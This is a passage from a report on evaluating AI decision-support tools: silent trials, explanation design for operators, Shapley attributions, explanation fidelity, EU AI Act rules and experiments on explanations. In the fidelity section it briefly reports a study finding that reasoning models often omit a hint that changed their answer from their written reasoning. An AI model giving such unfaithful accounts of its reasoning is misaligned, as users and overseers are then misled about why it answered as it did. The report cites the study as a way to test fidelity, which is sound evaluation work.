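Project Bluebird, led by the British air traffic company NATS, deals with this through simulation. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that NATS planned a trial for 2026 in which an AI agent receives live flight data through a one-way connection and directs copies of the aircraft in a "digital twin", a computer model of the airspace. Researchers then compare its performance with the human controllers'. The results depend on how realistic the model is. Controllers who tried it have objected, for example, that an aircraft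 wouldn't have entered where it did or that a sector was the wrong shape.

The project also tested its agents before connecting them to live traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes how researchers adapted the assessment from NATS's basic course for trainee controllers. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry body CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the agents failed their first exams. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. Cannon blames a lack of processing power rather than the agent's logic. The distinction would make little difference to a controller, so a silent trial should hold the tool to the same deadlines as the operator.

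### What published trials measure

Medicine has no agreed standard for silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed the published ones in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which appeared in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to the preprint, they found 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and kept 75. Even the name and purpose of a silent trial varied widely among those 75.

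Nearly all the papers reported technical measures such as AUROC or the share of flags that were correct. Far fewer checked the tool's output against clinicians' on-site findings about the patients, and those that did varied in how thoroughly they did so. The papers also gave less attention to how people would use the tool and to consulting those it would affect. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some trials used measures that weren't clinically useful.

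The kidney model shows that a silent trial can catch a disastrous fault, but these gaps and the variety among the 75 papers make it hard to say how often silent trials catch serious problems. The published cases may also be unrepresentative, since a hospital that drops a failed tool has little reason to write a paper about it.

An international group called CANAIRI is developing guidance on silent trials. Its commentary, *Artificial intelligence in context*, notes that hospitals can also use them to choose cut-offs and test data security and workflow. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the group prefers the term "translational trial" and wants these trials to include human factors, law, ethics and costs. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like hospitals to be required to run them before adopting AI tools. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues,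 July 2026) still called this stage of testing "conceptually unsettled". A mandate would therefore need to specify what a trial must measure, or a hospital could comply by reporting one AUROC.

### What a silent trial can't show

A silent trial can record errors in a tool's advice, but it can't show how people will react to that advice. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones.

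The pump plant can also store the tool's reason beside each recommendation and later check whether the crew found the worn bearing it mentioned. But this check doesn't show how planners would respond to the reason. They may be unconvinced by an accurate reason, or follow bad advice because the reason sounds plausible. In the table, always following the tool gives 850 right decisions. To beat that figure, explanations would have to help planners recognize enough of the 100 cases in which they were right and the tool was wrong.

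A silent trial also cannot show whether the tool improves outcomes. Joshi and colleagues treat an AI tool as an intervention, like a treatment, whose benefit depends on the decisions it changes and the effects of those changes.

SickKids has designed its next study of the kidney model to measure clinicians' reactions. According to the trial record copied by Syfrah (2026), the study was due to start in August 2026 with 322 patients. A clinician writes a care plan without the model, sees its prediction and may then revise the plan. A second clinician, who doesn't know whether the first revised the plan, makes the final decision. The study can show how often the model changes plans and how the plans compare with experts' decisions. Because the design keeps the model from affecting children's care, it can't show whether they do better.

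### Withholding a correct warning

In the pump example, the tool was right and the planner wrong 170 times. Some of those cases were failures that the tool predicted but nobody prevented, because its warnings were stored for analysis and not shown to the planner. If the pump had carried acid, such a failure could have injured someone.

The main argument for running a tool silently is that nobody yet knows which of its warnings are correct. Kwong and colleagues argue that researchers have an ethical obligation to test AI where it poses minimal risk. Their model was built to predict whether a child would need surgery, which 34 of 44 families surveyed after clinic visits said they most wanted to know. The first trial supports their argument, because the model classed every kidney as obstructed, and acting on its output could have led to needless tests or surgery.

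This defence weakens as evidence accumulates. If the pump tool's lead held steady at seven points, the low end of the estimate would pass the break-even point after about 640 decisions, or nearly eight months. The plant can set one or two review dates in advance and end the trial early if the evidence is already strong, since continuing for months would withhold useful advice and teach the plant little more. It shouldn't check every week and stop at the first good result, because chance alone will sometimes produce one.

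Some warnings are too serious to leave unread for even a few weeks. The plant could assign an engineer who plays no part in planning to review any warning of a dangerous failure. The engineer would check the pump with a handheld vibration meter and act on the measurement rather than the tool's warning. The team would mark these cases and analyse them separately, since the trial would no longer be silent for them. Reviewing these warnings makes the comparison less clean, but it is justified where someone could be hurt.

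Warnings still unresolved when the trial ends raise a different problem. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that some of the X-rays they counted as false alarms may have shown undiagnosed cancers. Radiologists still read those X-rays as usual, so the patients received their normal care. The team had anonymised the data before analysing them, which protected patients' privacy but meant the analysts couldn't trace a worrying result to a person. If someone outside the analysis had kept a key linking results to patients, doctors could have looked again at the most suspicious images. Before the trial starts, a hospital has to decide whether to keep such a key, because it can't recreate one afterwards.

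## Designing explanations for operators

Before planners see the tool's advice, the plant has to decide what explanation to show with it. A data scientist debugging the model needs different information from a planner who must choose pumps by Monday morning. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, reports that most explanations suit technical experts and recommends starting with the questions operators ask.

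### Five questions about one warning

Suppose the pump tool recommends opening pump 14, which circulates cooling water. It estimates a 30 percent chance that the crew would find a fault needing repair, well above the 6 percent or so at which an inspection pays for itself. The planner might ask five questions about this warning. The answers below are invented, like the plant:

| Planner's question | Type of explanation | Text on the screen |
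|---|---|---|
| Why this pump? | Feature attribution: how much each reading raised or lowered the estimate | "With normal readings, the estimate would be 2%. Vibration adds 19 points and bearing temperature adds 9." |
| Why now? | Feature attribution, starting from last week's readings | "Last week's estimate was 5%. Vibration has since risen from 3 to 7 mm/s. Temperature hasn't changed." |
| How sure is the tool? | Uncertainty range | "The crew found faults in 16 of the last 50 pumps with estimates near 30%. The long-run rate is probably between 20% and 45%." |
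| What happened last time? | Similar past cases | "Pump 9 had similar readings in March, and the crew replaced a worn bearing. Pump 14 had them in June, and the crew found only a loose sensor." |
| What if I do otherwise? | Counterfactual: how the estimate would change if something were different | "With normal vibration, the estimate would be 4% and the tool wouldn't recommend an inspection." |

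The last answer is about the tool, but the planner probably wants to know what will happen to the pump if the crew leaves it until next month. Answering that takes a forecast of how faults develop. The silent trial offers some evidence, because planners left alone some pumps that the tool had flagged without their knowledge, and the plant knows how many of those broke down. But the planners presumably left them alone because they seemed healthy, so the figure would probably understate the risk for a pump that worries them.

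An uncertainty range is useful only if it matches what the crew finds. The plant can check this with the stored results of the silent trial. About 30 percent of the pumps with estimates near 30 percent should have had faults.

The software finds past cases by comparing the current readings with stored ones and picking the closest. Its developers decide which differences count in that comparison, so it may match two pumps that vibrated alike even though one had a much older bearing. The screen should also include cases in which the crew found nothing wrong. If it shows only cases in which the crew found a fault, every warning will look better supported than it is.

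### How a feature attribution is computed

A common method uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the "players" are the sensor readings and the "payoff" is the rise in the estimate. With only two readings, the calculation for pump 14 is short:

1. Choose a baseline. The plant uses normal vibration and normal temperature, for which the model estimates a 2 percent chance of a fault.
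2. Run the model on every mixture of real and normal readings. It gives 14 percent with only the real vibration reading, 4 percent with only the real temperature and 30 percent with both.
3. Add the real readings one at a time, in every possible order. If vibration comes first, it adds 12 points and temperature then adds 16. If temperature comes first, it adds 2 and vibration then adds 26.
4. Average the results for each reading. Vibration gets (12 + 26) / 2 = 19 points and temperature gets (2 + 16) / 2 = 9. Together they account for the whole rise from 2 to 30 percent.

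In general, for reading *i* out of *n* readings, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other readings. |S| is the number of readings in the set, and v(S) is the model's estimate when the readings in *S* have their real values and the rest are at the baseline. With 20 readings there are more than a million mixtures, so software usually works from a sample or uses shortcuts suited to the type of model.

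If the bearing had a normal temperature, the estimate would drop by 16 points, from 30 to 14 percent, but a planner who sees that temperature "adds 9 points" may expect it to drop by only 9. The figures differ because half of the 28-point rise occurs only when both readings are high, and the method splits that half equally between them.

The attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is last week's readings, vibration accounts for the entire 25-point rise, because the bearing was already hot then. Both attributions are correct, but they use different baselines, so the screen has to state which one it uses.

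Some of the mixtures may also be unrealistic. If hot bearings in this plant nearly always vibrate, the model was trained on very few that don't, so its 4 percent estimate for that case is unreliable, but the attribution still depends on it.

Finally, an attribution describes what influenced the model's estimate, which may not be what is damaging the pump. Suppose the crew services troublesome pumps more often. The model may learn that a recent service goes with a higher risk. If the screen lists "serviced last month" as a reason for concern, a planner could wrongly conclude that servicing harms pumps.

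### What industrial operators made of explanations

The EXPLAIN project tested explanations with industrial operators between 2022 and 2025. Its 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden built prototypes for pulp mills, mines, power plants and electronics factories, and revised them over three rounds.

The project found that operators reason about causes, whereas attributions often reflect correlations. This is a particular problem in a pulp mill's digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips, because a change in the settings can take hours to have a visible effect. The operator needs to know which setting to change, and a list of readings that tend to accompany bad pulp doesn't identify it.

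Yet at a German power plant, operators rated feature importance, a form of attribution, as the most helpful explanation for unusual sensor readings. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The operators wanted to know where a problem came from so they could send someone to the right place, and a correlation is often good enough for that. The pump planners' task is closer to the power plant operators', since the planners choose which pump to open and the crew then finds the cause.

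In a prototype for a Swedish mining company, operators found it helpful to see strategies that had worked before in similar conditions. But the screen drew the old trends over the current ones, which operators could find confusing. The pump tool could avoid this by showing past cases in a separate panel with their dates. At the power plant, operators especially liked past cases that came with logbook entries, because these suggested a solution.

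Operators of the mining prototype also differed in how well they understood the uncertainty band, a shaded area around a forecast. That is one reason to give the pump planners a count instead, such as 16 faults in 50 inspections, though EXPLAIN didn't compare the two formats.

Designers treat the model and the program that explains it as separate, but operators often don't. If the pump tool makes a good recommendation but gives an absurd reason for it, planners may blame the whole tool. The guidebook therefore advises evaluating the model's performance and the explanation's accuracy separately.

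These findings are mostly operators' opinions of prototypes, so they help a designer avoid confusing screens but don't show that an explanation improves decisions.

### From the planner's desk to the screen

The project's design procedure begins with watching people work. An observer at the pump plant might notice that a planner phones the control room before dropping any pump from the list, because the operators there can hear the pump. No sensor records what they hear, so it might never come up in an interview about "AI needs".

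Brown's *For successful machine learning tools, talk with end users* describes a similar gap at a hospital network in New York state, which had a tool for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital. Care managers noticed that it missed some patients they considered high-risk. They knew, for example, that a patient lived alone or had no car, but those facts were in free-text notes that the developers couldn't add to the model. The developers instead displayed them next to the risk score.

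The pump tool could likewise show the latest control-room complaint beside each recommendation, with a note that the estimate doesn't take it into account. For the 100 cases in the silent trial that only the planner got right, a list of the information the tool lacks may help more than a detailed account of the information it has.

The next step is to turn what the observer saw into questions in the planners' own words. For example, a planner who asks "Why is this pump above the one on the acid line?" wants a comparison between two pumps, so the explanation should use the pump on the acid line as its baseline. A general statement such as "The planner needs transparency" gives a designer little guidance.

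Designers can then sketch answers on paper and show them to planners before programming anything. EXPLAIN recommends rough prototypes while many designs are still possible, and realistic ones later for testing specific tasks. For realistic tests, the pump plant can use the stored cases with known outcomes from its silent trial. The test should include cases in which the tool was wrong, so that planners can't do well by agreeing with everything.

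The guidebook suggests combining surveys, interviews and observed tasks. It reproduces one survey, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in which people rate how far they agree with nine statements, such as that the explanation was easy to understand. A planner could agree with all nine after reading a clear but false explanation. A better test of understanding is to ask planners what the tool would recommend if the vibration fell to normal, then run the model and compare their answers with its output. The plant should book the planners' time early, since the project had trouble recruiting experienced operators, who are often too busy to take part.

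Explanations should use variables that planners recognise. In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) asked 15 staff at an aerospace company to sort 15 features of a planning tool by whether they helped or hindered explainability. The participants consistently regarded technical jargon as a hindrance but gave the highest priority to transparency about the algorithm, so they apparently wanted a plain-language explanation of how the tool worked. They also valued feedback on their inputs and error messages with instructions on what to do. Because the sample was small and came from one company, the study is more useful as a source of ideas than as a firm ranking.

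The pump model may use 40 measurements derived from the vibration sensor, most of which mean nothing to a planner. Shapley values can be added together, so the screen can show one total for "vibration". But if one measurement adds 12 points and another subtracts 10, the total of 2 hides two large, opposing effects that might point to a faulty sensor. The software could flag such cases for an engineer.

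Planners don't need all five answers for every pump. At the power plant, operators preferred to open the dashboard when they wanted it rather than have it always visible. The weekly list could give one line for each pump, with the rest a click away. The plant also has to check that the explanations arrive on time, because some methods take a lot of computing.

### Whether the explanation is true of the tool

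An explanation's *fidelity* is how accurately it describes what produced the tool's recommendation. Even a clear and relevant explanation can be inaccurate. Fidelity doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is right, and it is most valuable when the recommendation is wrong.

A loose sensor can lead the tool to rank a pump low even though it is grinding. If the screen gives "low vibration" as the reason, a planner who has heard the pump will suspect the sensor. If it gives "recently serviced", which is true but had little effect on the estimate, the planner may accept the advice. Both reasons sound equally sensible, so planners can't judge an explanation's fidelity by reading it.

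Some models, such as a short set of rules, are simple enough to act as their own explanation. For a complex model, developers usually add a second program that produces explanations afterwards, the approach EXPLAIN concentrated on. This program can misdescribe the model. Some methods fit a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and the formula may fail for a pump with only slightly different readings. Exact Shapley values reflect the model's own arithmetic, but software that works from a sample can only approximate them.

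The data team can test an explanation's fidelity to the model by changing the inputs. If the explanation lists vibration as the main reason, replacing the vibration reading with a normal one should change the estimate a lot, and replacing a reading that the explanation leaves out should change it little. The team can run this test on hundreds of stored cases. It should also replace randomly chosen readings for comparison, because a useful explanation should identify the readings that affect the estimate better than a random choice does.

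Factory inspectors tried an EXPLAIN prototype that highlighted the part of an image that had most influenced the model. They thought odd highlights could reveal images the model had misread, which developers could then add to the training data. However, an odd highlight can also come from the program that draws it, so developers should check that highlights accurately show what influenced the model before retraining it.

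Language models write fluent reasons for their answers whether or not those reasons produced the answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on any model a vendor proposes.

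The pump plant could use a language model more safely by giving it the computed attributions and asking it only to put them into a sentence. Software can then check the numbers in the sentence against the originals. After the user evaluation, the developers added a feature to the power-plant prototype that puts predictions into words, so the operators' ratings don't cover it.

### Using a simpler model instead

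The plant could avoid much of the fidelity problem by choosing a model that planners can read. For example, the tool might recommend an inspection if vibration has doubled in a month, or if the bearing is hot and nobody has opened the pump for a year. Planners would know exactly why the tool recommended inspecting a pump, but the recommendations might be less accurate.

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measured this cost for a retailer deciding which customers should get a coupon. The data came from a 2003 experiment in which the retailer mailed coupons for $10 off the next purchase to customers chosen at random from a list of 176,961. Zhang used four-fifths of the data to develop targeting methods and the rest to estimate the profit from each method.

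The most profitable method, a neural network whose workings people can't easily follow, earned an estimated $3.03 per customer. The simple alternative was a one-sentence rule with three conditions: mail people who bought many items at Christmas over the past two years but didn't spend heavily in spring, and people who spent little during last year's holiday promotion. That rule earned $2.80, or 7.5 percent less. When rules had more than three conditions, the difference from the network was not statistically significant.

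The 7.5 percent figure understates the loss for someone deciding whether to buy a tool. Mailing everyone would have earned $2.42 per customer, so the network added 61 cents and the simple rule added 38 cents. By that measure, the simple rule lost more than a third of the network's benefit.

If the pump plant lost the same share of its 70 extra right decisions, about 43 would remain, and the net return from always following the tool would fall from €80,000 to about €26,000. To make up the difference, the clearer rule would have to help planners catch about 27 more of the tool's mistakes. That is a large number, since planners working alone had avoided only 100 of them.

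The loss may not be the same in maintenance, though. Zhang thinks the simple rule did well because customers responded to the coupon in fairly similar ways, and expects complex models to do better where responses vary more or there is more data. The plant can easily measure its own loss by testing a simple and a complex model on the same old records. If the two perform about equally well, it should choose the simple one.

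How developers obtain the simple rule may also matter. Zhang also trained a neural network first and then looked for the three-condition rule that came closest to the network's profit. That rule earned only $2.59. Zhang argues that a rule copied from a complex model inherits the model's mistakes, so developers should fit the rule directly to the data. The argument is sound, but the experiment probably exaggerates the difference because the copying method had to split its training data between the network and the rule, while the direct method could use all of it.

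Zhang's figures also show why a raw agreement rate is a poor measure of fidelity. The directly fitted rule and the network each mailed only about 18 percent of customers, and they made the same choice for 76 percent of customers. A rule that mailed nobody would have agreed with the network more often, about 82 percent of the time. The fitted rule picked out only about a third of the customers the network would have mailed, so it would explain the network poorly, although it works well as a policy of its own. For the pump tool, the data team should check agreement separately for the pumps the tool flags and the pumps it doesn't.

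### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act applies its main explanation duties to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 of the amended text published by the European Commission requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, "where applicable". This appears to let a provider comply without giving a reason for every recommendation.

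Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A reason beside each recommendation could help them interpret the output, but an overly persuasive one could make them less alert to over-reliance.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

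Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the operator. If an organisation uses an Annex III system to make a decision that someone believes significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A rejected job applicant might use this right, but not a recruiter puzzled by a ranking.

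The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment didn't postpone it, so it falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the article may have little practical effect before then.

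Whether the pump tool is high-risk depends on its purpose and on where the plant uses it. Annex III covers safety components in essential services such as water and electricity supply. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The regulation's introductory text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance optimisation. A tool that only saves a factory unnecessary inspections probably wouldn't be high-risk, but a waterworks that relied on the same tool to prevent dangerous failures might have to treat it as high-risk. Even then, Article 86 wouldn't apply, because it excludes safety components in these services, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

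A tool could still count as high-risk with a planner in charge. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November 2026.

In American health care, an explanation can help determine whether a tool counts as a medical device. Federal law excludes some software that advises clinicians, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exclusion in guidance it reissued in 2026. One criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This gives developers a commercial reason to show their evidence. But the criterion concerns what the software lets clinicians do, and a busy doctor may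 still accept a recommendation without reviewing its basis.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays more attention to the conditions in which people use explanations. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for people using the system at work. These users should get understandable, reliable and relevant information, at a suitable level of detail and at the right time. An air traffic controller with seconds to act may have time for only a short cue, whereas an investigator can spend days on the full record. The pump planners have a few minutes for each pump on a Monday morning.

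## What experiments show about explanations

The case for staging rested on the assumption that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Experiments usually test this by giving two groups the same kind of advice and showing only one group the explanation. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of explained AI advice. People who received advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who received advice without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

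Each study scored people by the share of decisions they got right. Because some tasks are harder than others, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with explained advice scored higher than about 70 percent of people working alone, and an effect of 0.09 means that person scored higher than about 54 percent of people with unexplained advice. If there were no difference, the figure would be 50 percent. The two effects come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other isn't quite valid, but most of the benefit clearly comes from the advice itself.

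If the standard deviation of the planners' scores at the invented pump plant is five percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would add about 4.5 right decisions per 1,000, worth €9,000 a year. The simple, readable model from the previous section would need about 27 more per 1,000 to make up for its lower accuracy.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or participants dropped after the groups were formed. The average effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with the lowest risk. The last figure is not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The lowest-risk studies are therefore consistent with a small average benefit but not a large one.

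An average can hide large differences between settings. Haag measured these with I², the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error can't account for. It was 86 percent for the comparison with no help and 50 percent for the comparison with unexplained advice. In the second comparison, removing five unusual results of the 68 cut I² to 15 percent and left the average effect at 0.10. Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of these settings and a substantial difference, good or bad, in a few.

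Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the type of explanation alone is a poor guide to whether it will help.

The analysis covers only classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options and each choice is right or wrong. This includes the pump planners' choice between inspecting a pump and leaving it, but not deciding how many coats to send to a shop. Haag left out studies that gave explanations only after the task, so the results don't show whether people learn from such explanations. Some of the groups with "unexplained" advice also saw a confidence score, which counts as an explanation in this report. The 0.09 is therefore mostly the effect of adding a reason, and is weak evidence about the value of confidence scores.

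The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The surgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with both. The gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

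### Siemens and Tapestry

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, measured whether people followed the tool when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong, which overall accuracy doesn't show. They tested professionals on realistic tasks because earlier experiments had mostly used laypeople or simplified work.

At a Siemens electronics factory, 48 workers each had 35 minutes to check 200 product images for defects. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from the software. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where a defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

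The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and faultless items so that nobody can do well by passing everything. Workers with heatmaps scored 96.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for those without. Radiologists with heatmaps scored 83.8 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for those without. Both differences were statistically significant, and the heatmaps didn't slow either group down.

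The two groups improved in different ways, however:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers got better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, while the radiologists mainly became more willing to agree with the software, whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists' performance still improved because the software was right most of the time. They found 90.4 percent of the X-rays with lesions with or without the heatmap, so they improved by raising fewer false alarms.

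The gains also look smaller when compared with the software's accuracy on its own, which was 95.6 percent on the factory images and 82.2 percent on the X-rays. Workers who saw only the quality score did much worse than the software, and adding the heatmap raised their performance to slightly above the software's.

At Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, a model that people could understand led to worse decisions. The company's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there with two models that performed about equally well. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, one model was a weighted average of the last three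 weeks' sales. The other used machine learning on 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays, and was hard to interpret. Each model supplied the recommendations for half of the decisions.

The allocators overruled the simple model more often. As a result, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less. The researchers interviewed 14 employees to find out why the allocators had overruled it. When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, allocators worked out a story about how it had gone wrong and changed the recommendation accordingly. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", because the allocators understood the process less well than they thought.

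The allocators couldn't troubleshoot the complex model, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. The researchers think the allocators accepted its advice because of both facts together. Because the experiment compared a readable model with an opaque one that colleagues had vouched for, it can't show how allocators would have treated an opaque model from an outside vendor.

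A laboratory experiment separates some of these causes. In Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues' *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, online participants ran an imaginary bread shop and ordered loaves each day before they knew demand. After choosing an order, most saw a suggestion from an algorithm, which was the same for everyone. People who knew nothing specific about the algorithm followed it in 45.2 percent of rounds. Those who saw step by step how it calculated its suggestion followed it in 39.9 percent, and those who also learned the reasoning behind its design followed it in 35.7 percent.

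Only the larger of those two drops is statistically significant by the usual standard. But it occurred with no colleagues vouching for the algorithm and no change of model, so overconfidence probably played a part at Tapestry too. It was also costly, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm would have.

The results from Siemens and Tapestry are compatible because only the Siemens explanation let people check the model's answer right away. A factory worker could compare the highlighted spot with the reference picture and see within seconds whether a component was missing. A Tapestry allocator who knew that a recommendation was an average of recent sales could see how the model had arrived at it, but not how many people would come into the shop next week. Allocators could question the formula, but they couldn't find out whether they or the model had been right until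 the goods had sold.

With the complex model, the allocators relied on colleagues who had already tested it. This helped the company because the model's advice was better than the allocators' corrections. If the model had been poor, the same reliance would have spread its mistakes to every shop.

### How explanations mislead

Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, 47 of which compared people who had heatmaps with people who didn't. Of those 47 studies, 55 percent reported at least one benefit, 30 percent at least one harm, and 70 percent at least one result with no effect. The percentages overlap because one study can report several results, and they don't measure how large the effects were.

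Whether heatmaps helped depended partly on what people had to judge. In some studies, people judged the model, for instance by working out whether it had relied on an image's caption instead of the object in the picture. Heatmaps often helped here, mostly when the model was wrong. In other studies, people judged the image itself, which is closer to what a pump planner does. Heatmaps seldom helped with this, and when they did, it was usually because the model was right. Medical specialists generally classified images no better with heatmaps than without. The tool's explanations might therefore be more useful to the pump plant's data team, when looking for faults in the model, than to the planners.

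Müller also found that people tend to assume the model is right when a heatmap highlights a sensible-looking area. In several studies, heatmaps made people agree with the model more often without making their judgments more accurate. In one study, heatmaps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, studied this in a simulated chocolate factory. In their second, better controlled experiment, 30 people looked at pictures of moulds that each held 81 chocolate bars and decided whether any bar had a small crack. They first received a simulated AI's judgement of whether the mould was faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed crack.

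When the box was in the right place, people made errors on 1.9 percent of moulds, compared with 32.7 percent without boxes. When the AI correctly announced a fault but the box marked an intact bar, the error rate was 54.1 percent, compared with 29.3 percent on equivalent moulds without boxes. In these errors, people rejected correct advice because its explanation was wrong. Eye tracking showed that with a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and looked at the real crack in 54 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent without a box.

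The boxes still cut the total error rate from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, because only a tenth of the trials had a misplaced box. If people kept reacting the same way, the boxes on correctly flagged moulds would do more harm than good only once more than half of them were misplaced. But even rare misplaced boxes can be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite older research on visual cues in which people relied more on more reliable cues, and so made more wrong decisions on the occasions when a cue was wrong.

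*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which clinicians still made mistakes when heatmaps revealed that a model was flawed. The 457 clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia and two other possible causes were. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

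The researchers also showed each clinician predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. A clinician could in principle have recognised that the model was relying on the wrong features.

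The difference between 11.3 and 9.1 points is too uncertain to show whether the heatmaps helped. The confidence interval runs from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have prevented some of the damage, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave much of it. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this case, they had to realise that a highlighted bone was a reason to distrust a prediction about the lungs.

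*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which 301 people judged answers from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A pump tool that wrote a paragraph about each pump could therefore make planners feel better informed without improving their choices.

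A newer experiment looks more encouraging at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw output from GPT-4, a language model that is now old, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

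Part of that gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

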